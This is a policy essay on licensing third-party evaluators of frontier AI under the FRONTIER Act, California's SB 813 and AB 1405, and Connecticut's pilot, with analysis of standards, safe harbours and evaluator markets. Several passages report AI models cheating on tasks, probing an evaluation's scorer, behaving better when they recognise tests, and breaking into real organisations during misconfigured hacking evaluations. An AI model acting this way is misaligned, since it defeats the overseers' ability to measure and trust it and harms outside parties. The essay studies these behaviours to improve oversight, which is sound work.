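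Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge whether the scheme worked, and its rapid growth shows only that manufacturers liked it. They argue that an auditor that captured one government would be unlikely to capture five or six. This is persuasive if each government does some checking itself. But they also warn that governments may rely on one another's supervision so much that together they do too little. An auditor would then need to satisfy only whichever government was still checking.

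The same choice arises inside the United States. The uniform audit standards in the FRONTIER Act would remove a developer's reason to play states off against one another. They could also prevent California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, from using its importance to demand stricter audits than Congress does.

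## Licence standards that cannot tell good evaluators from bad

Price competition among evaluators is safe only if the licence ensures that they all do good work, as Hadfield and Clark intend. If a careful evaluator charges $2 million, a careless one charges $500,000, and both can get a licence, a developer can save $1.5 million by choosing the careless one.

A government can end up licensing bad evaluators along with good ones if it defines the required outcome so vaguely that almost any evaluation satisfies it. The same can happen if it chooses an outcome so rare that an evaluator's record is weak evidence of the quality of its work, or if it judges applicants by how well they describe their methods instead of how well they find faults.

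### Vague outcomes in four American texts

When Hadfield and Clark use a principle instead of a number, as in their bioweapons example, a government expert group decides what the principle requires. The American laws and bills mostly leave that decision to the evaluator or the developer, or don't require anyone to make it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, comes closest to setting an outcome. An IVO would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both.

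Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether to approve a model. Suppose they agree that it will bring $20 billion in benefits a year and that it might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. One puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 per cent a year, an expected annual loss of $10 billion, and approves the model. The other puts it at 3 per cent, an expected annual loss of $30 billion, and refuses. Even twenty years without a catastrophe would be consistent with both estimates.

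Evaluators might also agree on every number and still reach opposite verdicts, because the definition doesn't establish how many lives a given economic benefit is worth, or whether a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves extra weight. Hadfield and Clark want a regulatory market partly so that democratically accountable bodies make such choices. The bill would leave those choices to private evaluators unless federal regulations settled them.

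Even if everyone could measure the risk, the definition would also let developers leave out safeguards that are worth far more than they cost. For example, a model with $20 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected losses would meet the standard, so its developer wouldn't have to add a $100 million safeguard that might halve those losses. The more useful a model is, the more risk its developer may leave in place. The regulations that the bill orders could demand more, since they must include minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for assessments.

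SB 813 is vague in a different way, because it describes the evaluator's competence but not the result it should test for. The enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces requires an IVO to have "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks" of AI and in identifying metrics and methods for assessing them. Two IVOs could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions about its safety without either contradicting the statute. The state agency could make the standard more specific when it writes the designation criteria, but the statute gives it no level of risk to start from.

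AB 1405 gives auditors the narrower task of examining the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". California's frontier AI law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so an auditor can compare what a developer promised with what it did. According to Mondaq, an AB 1405 report must describe whether the developer adhered to its internal safety standards. Competent auditors should agree on that question more often than on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. However, they could all agree that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was lax.

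Connecticut lets applicants propose the standard themselves. Under the pilot in the state's SB 5, an applicant would have to submit "a proposed definition of the acceptable levels of risk" for each risk it intends to evaluate, along with measurable metrics, target levels for those metrics and a protocol for checking that verified models continue to meet those targets, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Legislators later moved the pilot into HB 5222, which became Public Act No. 26-100. The General Assembly describes the new provisions as "substantially similar" in a further analysis.

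The design therefore allows licensed evaluators to reach opposite verdicts on the same product. Suppose that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 3,000 conversations. An evaluator whose approved target is one in 10,000 would refuse it, and an evaluator whose target is one in 1,000 would approve it. Both would be applying their targets correctly, and the developer would have reason to hire the second. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, said that Connecticut's evaluators would check products against "safety standards set by the state". That is true in the sense that the state's consumer protection commissioner must approve each applicant and sign an agreement that sets minimum verification standards, but the applicant, which will sell the verdicts, writes the first draft of the standard.

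The Connecticut approach has an advantage over the federal bill's weighing of benefits and risks, because anyone with access to the chatbot can test whether a verified model meets an evaluator's written target, such as one in 1,000. The commissioner could prevent evaluators from competing by setting looser targets if all five were required to use the strictest practicable figure for the same risk.

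| Text | Operative words | Who decides what is acceptable | Could two competent evaluators disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Benefits must "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk" | The evaluator, within federal regulations | Yes, about the probabilities and about how to weigh them |
| SB 813 | "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks" | Nobody, under the statute | Yes, and neither would breach a state standard |
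| AB 1405 | Controls "necessary for compliance with state law" | State law and the developer's own framework | Less often, but they could agree on a weak framework |
| Connecticut's pilot | "a proposed definition of the acceptable levels of risk" | The evaluator proposes and the commissioner approves | Yes, if they have different approved targets |

### What a clean record proves

Because catastrophes are rare, their absence among the models an evaluator approves is very weak evidence that its methods work. This limits how far a government can avoid arguments over the wording of standards by judging evaluators on results instead.

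Suppose that an evaluator has accumulated 20 client-years, such as five developers for four years each, without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* per client-year, and the years are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^20. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

highest plausible yearly rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

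So 20 client-years without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of about one every seven client-years, which would be intolerable. The evaluator would need about 300 such client-years to bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and the models an evaluator tested in its first year would be obsolete long before it had built up that record.

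A clean record is also weak evidence that an evaluator is good. Suppose each client of a careful evaluator has a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and each client of a careless evaluator has a 1 per cent chance. Over 20 client-years, the careful evaluator has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82 per cent chance. If government initially thought an evaluator was equally likely to be careful or careless, a clean record should raise its confidence that the evaluator is careful from 50 to about 55 per cent.

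The real evidence would be even weaker because client-years aren't independent. One developer may use the same safeguards on several models, and the absence of a capable attacker can make everyone's record look good at the same time. Government would learn much more from a catastrophe than from a year without one, but too late to prevent it.

This affects how much anyone can learn from Connecticut's pilot, which begins in July 2027 and which the state must evaluate by the end of 2028. If all five places are filled at the start and each evaluator has two clients throughout, the evaluation will cover 15 client-years. Fifteen client-years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a yearly rate of 18 per cent. But the pilot also covers privacy breaches and ordinary injuries, which may be common enough to count. Connecticut could therefore learn a good deal about evaluators of medical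 chatbots or hiring software, but almost nothing about evaluators of bioweapon risk.

### Near misses, planted flaws and comparison tests

Government can judge evaluators by events that happen more often than catastrophes. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An evaluator whose clients had many such incidents would deserve closer scrutiny.

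But counting incidents can penalise the best evaluators. A careful evaluator might persuade its clients to install better monitoring, and they would discover incidents that other developers missed. If licences depended on low totals, evaluators would have a reason to discourage monitoring or to argue that an event wasn't an incident. A fairer measure would be the share of incidents that the evaluator had warned about, though an evaluator could improve its score by warning about everything. No one knows how closely the frequency of minor incidents tracks the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer that is good at preventing theft may still be bad at preventing misuse.

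Planting flaws in models is a more direct test of skill. An examiner prepares models with known faults, such as a disabled safeguard or a phrase that triggers forbidden behaviour, and counts how many an applicant finds. Suppose there are 20 flaws, and a careful evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, while a careless one has a 50 per cent chance. With a pass mark of 15, about 99 per cent of careful evaluators would pass, but only about 2 per cent of careless ones would. A test lasting a few weeks would therefore separate them far better than a record of 20 years without a catastrophe.

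Examiners can plant only flaws they have thought of, so an evaluator may become skilled at finding hidden phrases but miss a model's unexpected ability to plan a cyberattack. Applicants may also share what they found, so the examiner would need new flaws for each round. Testing on small models would cost less, but success there might not carry over to frontier models. Testing on frontier models would require a developer to provide altered copies. Even so, an applicant that can't find the planted flaws probably shouldn't receive a licence.

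In a comparison test, several evaluators examine the same model without seeing one another's results. This can reveal careless work on real models, including failures to find faults that no examiner planted. If only one of five evaluators finds a way past the safeguards, the other four should explain why they missed it. Agreement is harder to interpret, because evaluators that use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote would then penalise an unusually perceptive evaluator. Evaluators should therefore get credit for finding faults that others can reproduce, rather than for agreeing with one another.

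### Judging evaluators by their paperwork

An applicant under SB 813 has to document its qualifications and methods. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar plan, including the qualifications of staff and subcontractors, how the applicant would prescribe corrective action, and how its methods would keep pace with technology. The federal official in charge would have to judge "every element" of the plan adequate. Connecticut's applicants must explain their methods, governance and personnel. None of the three requires applicants to find a fault in a model. All three governments have room to add a practical test, but an agency short of time and engineers will find a document easier to assess than a test.

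A written plan can reveal that an applicant has no biologists or doesn't know how to test an AI agent, and government can later compare the plan with the evaluator's conduct. But a weak evaluator can hire a consultant to write a good plan, copy a respected rival's methods or list experts who will spend little time on the work.

Registration under AB 1405 is an even weaker test of an auditor's skill. According to Mondaq, an auditor registers by providing its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it has, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards. After an audit, it must sign a statement that it followed the act, according to CalMatters' digest. The register helps trace misconduct, but a customer who sees a registration number in an advertisement may take it for proof of skill.

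California's efforts to avoid duplicate work could add to the problem. The agency must, as far as practicable, accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements as satisfying those of SB 813. According to Mondaq, work under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, might qualify after a gap analysis. That could save money on record-keeping and governance. But the standard lets a business choose many of its own objectives, so an audit can confirm that a company manages its AI systematically without showing that a model resists attack.

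The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audits, which would cover more developers than IVO assessments, have a similar weakness. A third party would report whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. The auditor would need demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts, but would not need a licence. Only the largest developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was adequate.

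Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that companies may test models to reassure the public rather than to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. They probably can if they specify what an evaluator must be able to detect, but requiring only a report will do little to prevent it.

Skill in one kind of evaluation also doesn't guarantee skill in another. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology list expertise ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. They also recommend examining the incentives inside AI companies. Few organisations could do all of this well, so a general licence would let an excellent cybersecurity team approve a model's biological safeguards. Connecticut sensibly limits each evaluator's programme to specific risks. The FRONTIER Act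 would let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment, and its regulations would provide for expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences.

### How far present methods can be trusted

A practical test of evaluators works only if the examiner knows roughly what the right answer is. Experts don't yet agree on how to find that answer for some of the most important properties of frontier models.

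METR's time horizon estimates illustrate the difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

An evaluator has to decide whether cheating shows that a model failed the task or that it resourcefully found another way to do it. Counting it as a failure makes sense for a customer who wants reliable software. But a government worried about what a model could do in pursuit of a goal could underestimate the danger if the successful result were ignored. If a licence required evaluators to report one number, two competent organisations that treated cheating differently could place the same model on opposite sides of a 100-hour threshold. METR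 didn't consider its June figures robust, and publishing the whole range was better than choosing one end. A licence standard should reward that candour, but an official who has to complete a form might prefer an evaluator that sounded more certain.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, which the agents could hardly have attempted without some awareness that they were in an evaluation. This case doesn't show how often other models detect tests, or that they behave better when they do. But if a model behaves better when tested, an evaluator can follow its approved method perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict.

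Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 ordinary runs, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 1 in 1,000 test runs. An evaluator that runs 500 tests has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with less than 1 per cent if the model couldn't recognise tests. Running more tests would eventually reveal some misbehaviour, but the evaluator would still underestimate its frequency by a factor of ten.

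Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, compare the results with records of ordinary use, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test. These methods all require access or expertise that a small evaluator may lack. A licence could at least require evaluators to report how they checked for test recognition and how much it might have affected their results. That wouldn't solve the scientific problem, but it would make it harder to present a result that shows no problems as stronger evidence than it is.

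### Security during a test

Testing dangerous abilities can cause harm. Jefferson Public Radio reports that AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites in 2026. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

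Some of the year's incidents occurred in tests involving Irregular, a private evaluation firm, but that alone does not show that the firm was at fault. When two organisations share a test, one may build the environment while the other controls the model's access to the internet, and each may assume that the other is watching. Before judging an evaluator over an incident, a licensing agency would need to know who configured the test, who could have stopped it, and when each side noticed the problem.

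A licence should cover an evaluator's security, because a mistake can hurt people who had no part in the test. The evaluator needs to protect sensitive material, including unreleased models and instructions for defeating their safeguards, and to keep its tests from affecting outside systems. An evaluator that encrypts its files well can still connect a hacking test to the open internet. Before granting a licence, government could require an evaluator to isolate its test systems, assign someone to monitor them, and show that it can stop a test quickly. The evaluator's contract with the developer should state who is responsible for each task.

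SB 813 covers evaluators' security only partly. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must include "lapses in cybersecurity" among the grounds to consider. But security is not among the criteria the agency must consider before designating an IVO, although the agency may add it. An evaluator might therefore have to prove its security only after a failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could impose reasonable security rules on its IVO, but the bill ties these rules to trade secrets and confidential business information. The rules would protect the developer's property but might not protect a stranger whose computer a model attacks.

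Strict security requirements would be expensive, particularly for small nonprofits that rent their computing power. Government could reduce the cost by applying the requirements only to tests that need strict security. For example, an evaluator that reviews documents about hiring software doesn't need the isolation that a hacking test requires.

### How a safe harbour magnifies the error

Lawsuits sometimes reveal false approvals, because the claimant's lawyers can demand internal records, question the evaluator's staff and show that the tests missed an obvious fault. A safe harbour can make such a lawsuit less likely to succeed, so fewer people are likely to sue. The developer has earned some of that protection if the licence standard is sound, but if the standard is weak, the safe harbour still protects the developer and removes one of the ways government might have discovered the weakness.

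For the invented evaluator described earlier, false approval is profitable when the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the evaluator has a reason to be honest. But if half of the discoveries come from lawsuits, a safe harbour that prevented all those lawsuits would reduce the chance to 15 per cent and make false approval profitable again.

Lawsuits are an imperfect check even without a safe harbour, because they usually begin after someone has been harmed, and the claimant may be unable to prove that a particular model contributed. A voluntary scheme also has to offer developers something, or few will pay to have their faults recorded. Both the strength of the protection and what a developer must do to get it therefore matter.

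The early drafts of SB 813 offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Critics have sometimes overstated this protection, as AI Frontiers does when it describes a shield from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm. According to the digests at CalMatters, certifiers would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", a phrase that set no numerical threshold. A claimant would therefore have had to rebut a presumption based on a certificate whose meaning depended largely on the organisation that issued it.

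The presumption could have helped expose weak evaluations, because a claimant trying to rebut it would have had a reason to challenge the certifier's methods in court. But claimants would have needed enough money and expertise to do this, and many would probably have settled or given up.

California's enacted rule is milder because it makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit. According to Mondaq, the wording is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit might also help the claimant if the report lists a fault that the developer then ignored. If the agency identifies a standard that mostly tests record-keeping, a developer could present an audit against that standard to a jury as evidence of care. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system, but the state's role might still impress a jury.

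Connecticut set more precise limits. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, a developer can use evidence of verification only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the risks the verification covered. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the evaluator about something material or failed to make a correction the evaluator required. The evidence is inadmissible in enforcement actions by the attorney general or a state agency, so a weak verification could still mislead a court, but only in a private case.

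The state's AI legislation also includes stronger protection that is easy to confuse with the pilot. An early April version of SB 5 contained a separate "safe harbor program", which, according to another Connecticut General Assembly analysis, would have protected AI users under the state's privacy and unfair trade practices laws if they followed programme guidelines. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that participants in a programme under the enacted law are presumed to comply with consumer protection and privacy laws and have at least 10 days to correct a violation before enforcement. This appears to be the separate programme, since evidence of verification under the pilot creates no presumption in enforcement actions.

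By contrast, the federal bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no safe harbour for developers. The bill would instead protect licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, as its earlier discussion draft did, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It would block new state rules on auditing frontier AI for catastrophic risk but preserve generally applicable laws, presumably including negligence law. A victim could still sue the developer and, in the process, uncover a poor evaluation.

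A government can reduce the damage from a weak licence by making a developer's legal protection depend on the evidence in each case. A court could give more weight to an evaluation that tested for the fault that caused the harm, and none to one that only reviewed the developer's policies. Developers would be less certain of the protection they paid for, but they would have a reason to choose a thorough evaluator, which they lack when any certificate protects them.

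### Who would tighten the standards

Supporters of the IVO model say broad wording lets licence standards keep up with the science. Fathom's (2026) statement on the FRONTIER Act argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It praises the bill for not freezing "a single testing method into statute" and for letting evaluators improve their methods under threat of losing their licences. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also defends the bill's flexibility as capabilities and best practices change.

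METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this defence. If Congress had set a legal limit on time horizons in 2025, evaluators might now be arguing over how to score cheating while more important risks went untested. A precise number can also encourage developers to train for the test. But these are reasons to keep the method flexible, and the bill also leaves the required outcome vague. A government could let evaluators choose how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and still decide what chance is too high. If nobody can estimate it well enough to apply a limit, then instead of licensing evaluators to certify that the risk is acceptable, a government could require specific safeguards until someone can.

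Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be mainly responsible for tightening standards. This official would have 180 days to write licensing rules and minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and would then review the framework requirements at least once a year, a reasonable schedule for a field that changes so quickly. The Under Secretary would have much less freedom to decide which models the rules cover. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to extend the rules to them.

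California's agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them to reflect new technology, changes in the law, "widely recognized industry standards" and emerging best practices. It must also hold working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, among others, but the law doesn't guarantee them places in the working groups.

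The engineers will know things that state officials don't, and competitors may expose one another's self-serving proposals. But they will be a weaker check where their interests agree, and they may all prefer a standard their companies already meet. Existing IVOs, which the agency may also consult, have a reason to favour the methods they already use. Safety experts could object, but some of the best qualified work for the developers or depend on them for access. Industry's influence is therefore likely to be strongest on the technical details that determine whether a vague standard becomes a demanding one.

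The agency must report the working groups' findings to the legislature, which gives outsiders some chance to see what happened. It would help if the report recorded who proposed each standard, who objected and what evidence they gave. Legislators could put an expiry date on broad wording, so that the agency had to replace it with a measurable target or explain publicly why the science still didn't allow one. Developers could lobby for repeated extensions, but they would have to request them publicly.

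## Markets with few evaluators and few developers

A government can enforce a strict standard only if developers can move to another evaluator when theirs loses its licence. Fathom expects the FRONTIER Act to produce "a competitive market of independent verifiers", but frontier AI may be too small to support one. Hadfield and Clark concede that, under their own model, "it will be difficult to sustain a competitive market of regulators" if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. Each evaluator needs several clients, and without the risk of losing some, it has little reason to keep investing in better tests. Hadfield and Clark add that competition can also fail in a larger market if one evaluator gains too large a share, switching costs too much or evaluators collude.

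### How many developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, only a "very large frontier developer" must retain an IVO. Such a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model above the bill's computing threshold. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have taken in more than $5 billion in gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, which average about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion a year. Only spending on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI counts towards the second amount, so the cost of a data centre that mainly serves customers might not count.

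No official list of these companies exists. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that the June discussion draft would cover, but that draft used a different threshold, $500 million in annual revenue. Those four and Meta probably meet the new threshold. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have far more than the required revenue and probably meet the spending requirement, so whether they qualify may depend on how much computing they have used to train their own models. The total is therefore probably five to eight American companies. A few Chinese developers that do business in the United States might also qualify, though making them open their records to an American evaluator would be hard.

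Regulators could reduce this number but not increase it, because they can only raise the financial and computing thresholds. King also points out that a company that has spent well over $10 billion but has no revenue yet would not need an IVO, because the requirement applies only to companies that meet both financial conditions. Such a company would also escape the annual compliance audit, because the bill's middle tier requires revenue of more than $50 million. King would require a company to hire an IVO if it met either condition. That would close the gap but probably add only one or two clients to the evaluators' market.

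The threshold may change before Congress votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, so evaluators would need another rare skill.

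### Why evaluators are hard to create and replace

An evaluator has to hire experts, secure its computers and develop tests before it can serve its first client. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An evaluator therefore can't spread those initial costs over many years.

Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year on staff, security and new tests, however many clients it has, plus $2 million per client. To cover its costs, it must charge $12 million if it has one client, $7 million each if it has two, and about $5.3 million each if it has three. The largest evaluator can therefore undercut the rest, and the market tends to shrink towards one or two firms. Serving six developers would cost a total of $52 million a year with four evaluators, but $22 million with one.

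Developers that each spend billions could easily pay the extra $30 million, so expense alone doesn't rule out four evaluators. But $52 million a year is a small market for investors, and Hadfield and Clark rely on investors to finance new testing technology. They expect today's nonprofits either to attract far larger donations or to become companies that raise capital. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubts that the money is available yet and says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

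Experts may be scarcer than money. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there aren't enough people with the right skills to staff IVOs for a strong regime, such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training them may take longer than many people realise. As a rough estimate of the numbers needed, Apollo's work at OpenAI occupies six people for four months, or 24 person-months, on one subject. If six developers each needed that much work on each of biology, hacking and loss of control, twice a year, the total would be 864 person-months, enough to occupy 72 specialists full time. That is a small workforce for most industries, but these specialists must be able to find faults that the developers' own staff have missed, and must turn down jobs at those developers.

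The pool of acceptable experts is smaller still. The FRONTIER Act would require an applicant to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but many of the best candidates learned their trade there. King hopes that former engineers from the major companies will found or join IVOs, and the Under Secretary would have to decide how recently they could have worked there or whether they could keep their shares. Politics may exclude others. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI catastrophes. An administration that distrusted the movement could turn away several of the most experienced groups.

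An evaluator is hard to replace once it has access to a developer's systems and knows how they work. The developer must vet the new evaluator's staff, set up secure accounts or rooms for them, and assign its own engineers to explain the systems. The new evaluator then needs time to learn, as the outside researchers at OpenAI did, and has to rediscover much of what its predecessor knew.

High switching costs make it hard for a client to dismiss an evaluator for being strict, but equally hard to dismiss one for being slow or careless. They also let an established evaluator raise its prices, and they make it hard for a new evaluator to win a first client even if its tests are better.

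### Who could do the work today

CNBC describes the current AI evaluators as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Few were set up to assess a whole company, and each is strongest in one or two fields.

| Evaluator | Form and funding | Main speciality |
|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit; takes no payment for evaluations; donors pledged about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme | What AI agents can do alone, and loss of control |
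| Apollo Research | British; early money from philanthropy | Deception by models |
| Transluce | US nonprofit | Models' behaviour, and tools for studying it |
| Redwood Research | US nonprofit | Loss of control |
| Irregular | Company; raised $80 million from investors in 2025 | Hacking |
| Goodfire | Company with outside investors | The internal workings of models |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Broad AI consulting and safety testing |
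| UK AI Security Institute | Government body; began with £100 million of public money | Several fields, including weapons and hacking |

Other organisations support the field without adding many testers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on how audits should be done, and Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Stosz is also head of governance at Transluce, so counting organisations overstates the number of separate teams.

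The FRONTIER Act would require more than any of the small groups now offers. An IVO would judge a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards across every kind of catastrophic risk, including risks from models that the developer uses only internally. Small groups could sell their expertise as subcontractors without becoming full IVOs, under the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. But if the best biology team worked for all four IVOs, a government could revoke one IVO's licence and still depend on the same team to judge bioweapon risk.

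Large consulting and accounting firms are natural candidates to lead such assessments, and some have already bought specialists. Accenture owns Faculty, and Hadfield and Clark note that in April 2024 Deloitte acquired Gryphon Scientific, which had red-teamed Anthropic's models for bioweapon risk. These firms could survive the loss of an AI client. But they may also want to sell the same client other services, and Deloitte's industry has its own history of too few firms.

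### Living on one or two clients

Suppose that six developers share four evaluators, and that two evaluators have two clients each while the other two have one each. If all clients pay the same fee, losing one would cost an evaluator either half its revenue or all of it.

Losing one client could close an evaluator that has only a few. The hypothetical evaluator described earlier found a false approval profitable when the chance of discovery was below 25 per cent, because a refusal put one client worth $10 million at risk. If it has two such clients and can't cover its costs with one, losing either would close it and cost it the full $20 million, so the break-even chance of discovery rises to 50 per cent.

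An evaluator with many clients can still be too lenient with one of them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts even though Enron supplied little of its revenue. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. The total was equal to about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue the following year, which was about $9.3 billion. Andersen may have approved the accounts because the partners who handled Enron depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did. In an AI evaluator with two clients, the whole organisation would be as dependent on its clients as those partners were on Enron.

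A developer can also depend on its evaluator. If every other evaluator is fully booked, the developer can't carry out a threat to leave, so its evaluator can be strict without losing it as a client. But that protection would end as soon as a rival had room for the developer. The evaluator might also settle for keeping its current client and stop improving its tests.

### Too few evaluators to punish one

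In March 2002 US prosecutors indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice, because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Andersen had employed about 85,000 people worldwide. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

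When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the government acted against it, the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. Mergers had already reduced it from eight since the late 1980s. In a 2003 study, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that nearly nine in ten of the former Andersen clients it traced had moved to one of the remaining four. In 2008 the GAO found that those four audited 98 per cent of US public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Smaller auditors existed, but they lacked the staff, international offices and reputation to take over such clients.

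The authorities then had to consider what would happen if another firm collapsed. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four large auditors, admitted criminal wrongdoing over fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted a payment of $456 million, deferred the charge and later dropped it. The Justice Department said it wanted to protect innocent employees and others from the consequences of a conviction. Many observers believe officials also feared being left with three large auditors. This is plausible, but we can't tell from this case whether that fear affected the decision, because concern for KPMG's staff would have been a good reason for restraint even in a market with twenty auditors.

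The FRONTIER Act tries to remove this discretion. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding, for example, that its methods have become obsolete or that it has seriously departed from its approved plan. But an official may take a long time to make that finding if few other evaluators are available. The section on IVOs gives developers no set period to replace one that has lost its licence, so revocation could also put its clients in breach of the law.

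Whether a government can carry out its threat to disqualify an evaluator depends on how much spare capacity the others have. If four evaluators serve six developers and each can handle two, the government can disqualify one and the other three can just cover all six. If every evaluator is already full with its present clients, disqualifying any of them leaves one or two developers without an evaluator. Conflicts of interest reduce the choice further, since an evaluator that has helped a developer design its safeguards shouldn't take over that developer's evaluation.

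A government can use a partial penalty when it can't do without an evaluator. In 2023, because of failures in the audits of the payments company Wirecard, Germany's audit regulator barred the German arm of EY, another of the Big Four audit firms, from taking new audit clients of public importance for two years, but let it keep its existing clients. A similar ban would hurt a growing AI evaluator, but it would have little effect on one that already had all the clients it could serve.

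### Queues, and what governments do about them

A shortage of evaluators can also weaken the standard by forcing government to postpone it. In the European Union, most medical devices beyond the simplest need a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national government has approved to assess them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened the rules for both devices and notified bodies, and required every notified body to apply for approval again. The new rules took effect in May 2021, and the last certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in May 2024.

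Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, according to the European Commission, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 new certificates. Of the almost 22,800 old certificates, 17,095 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. At the start of 2023 there were 36 approved notified bodies, about one for every 630 old certificates, and a new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that manufacturers applied and signed a contract with a notified body by set dates in 2024.

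The extension kept useful devices in hospitals, but it also let products approved under rules that legislators had judged too weak stay on sale for more than three or four years longer than planned. The shortage of notified bodies doesn't explain all the delay, because many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. But they had less reason to hurry once they could see that the EU would have to move the deadline.

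Frontier AI would have much less paperwork. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would need an IVO report at least every six months, so six developers would need at least 12 a year. But the few people able to do a particular test could be busy, and a 13-month wait would outlast the commercial life of many models.

The bill's timetable could make a shortage worse. Developers that already qualify must retain an IVO within a year of the first licence that goes to an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". Licensing a single IVO with room for one client would therefore start the one-year period for all of these developers. A developer that failed to find an IVO in time could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the section makes no exception for a shortage. The first IVO would have great bargaining power, and officials would be under pressure to license weaker applicants before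 the deadline.

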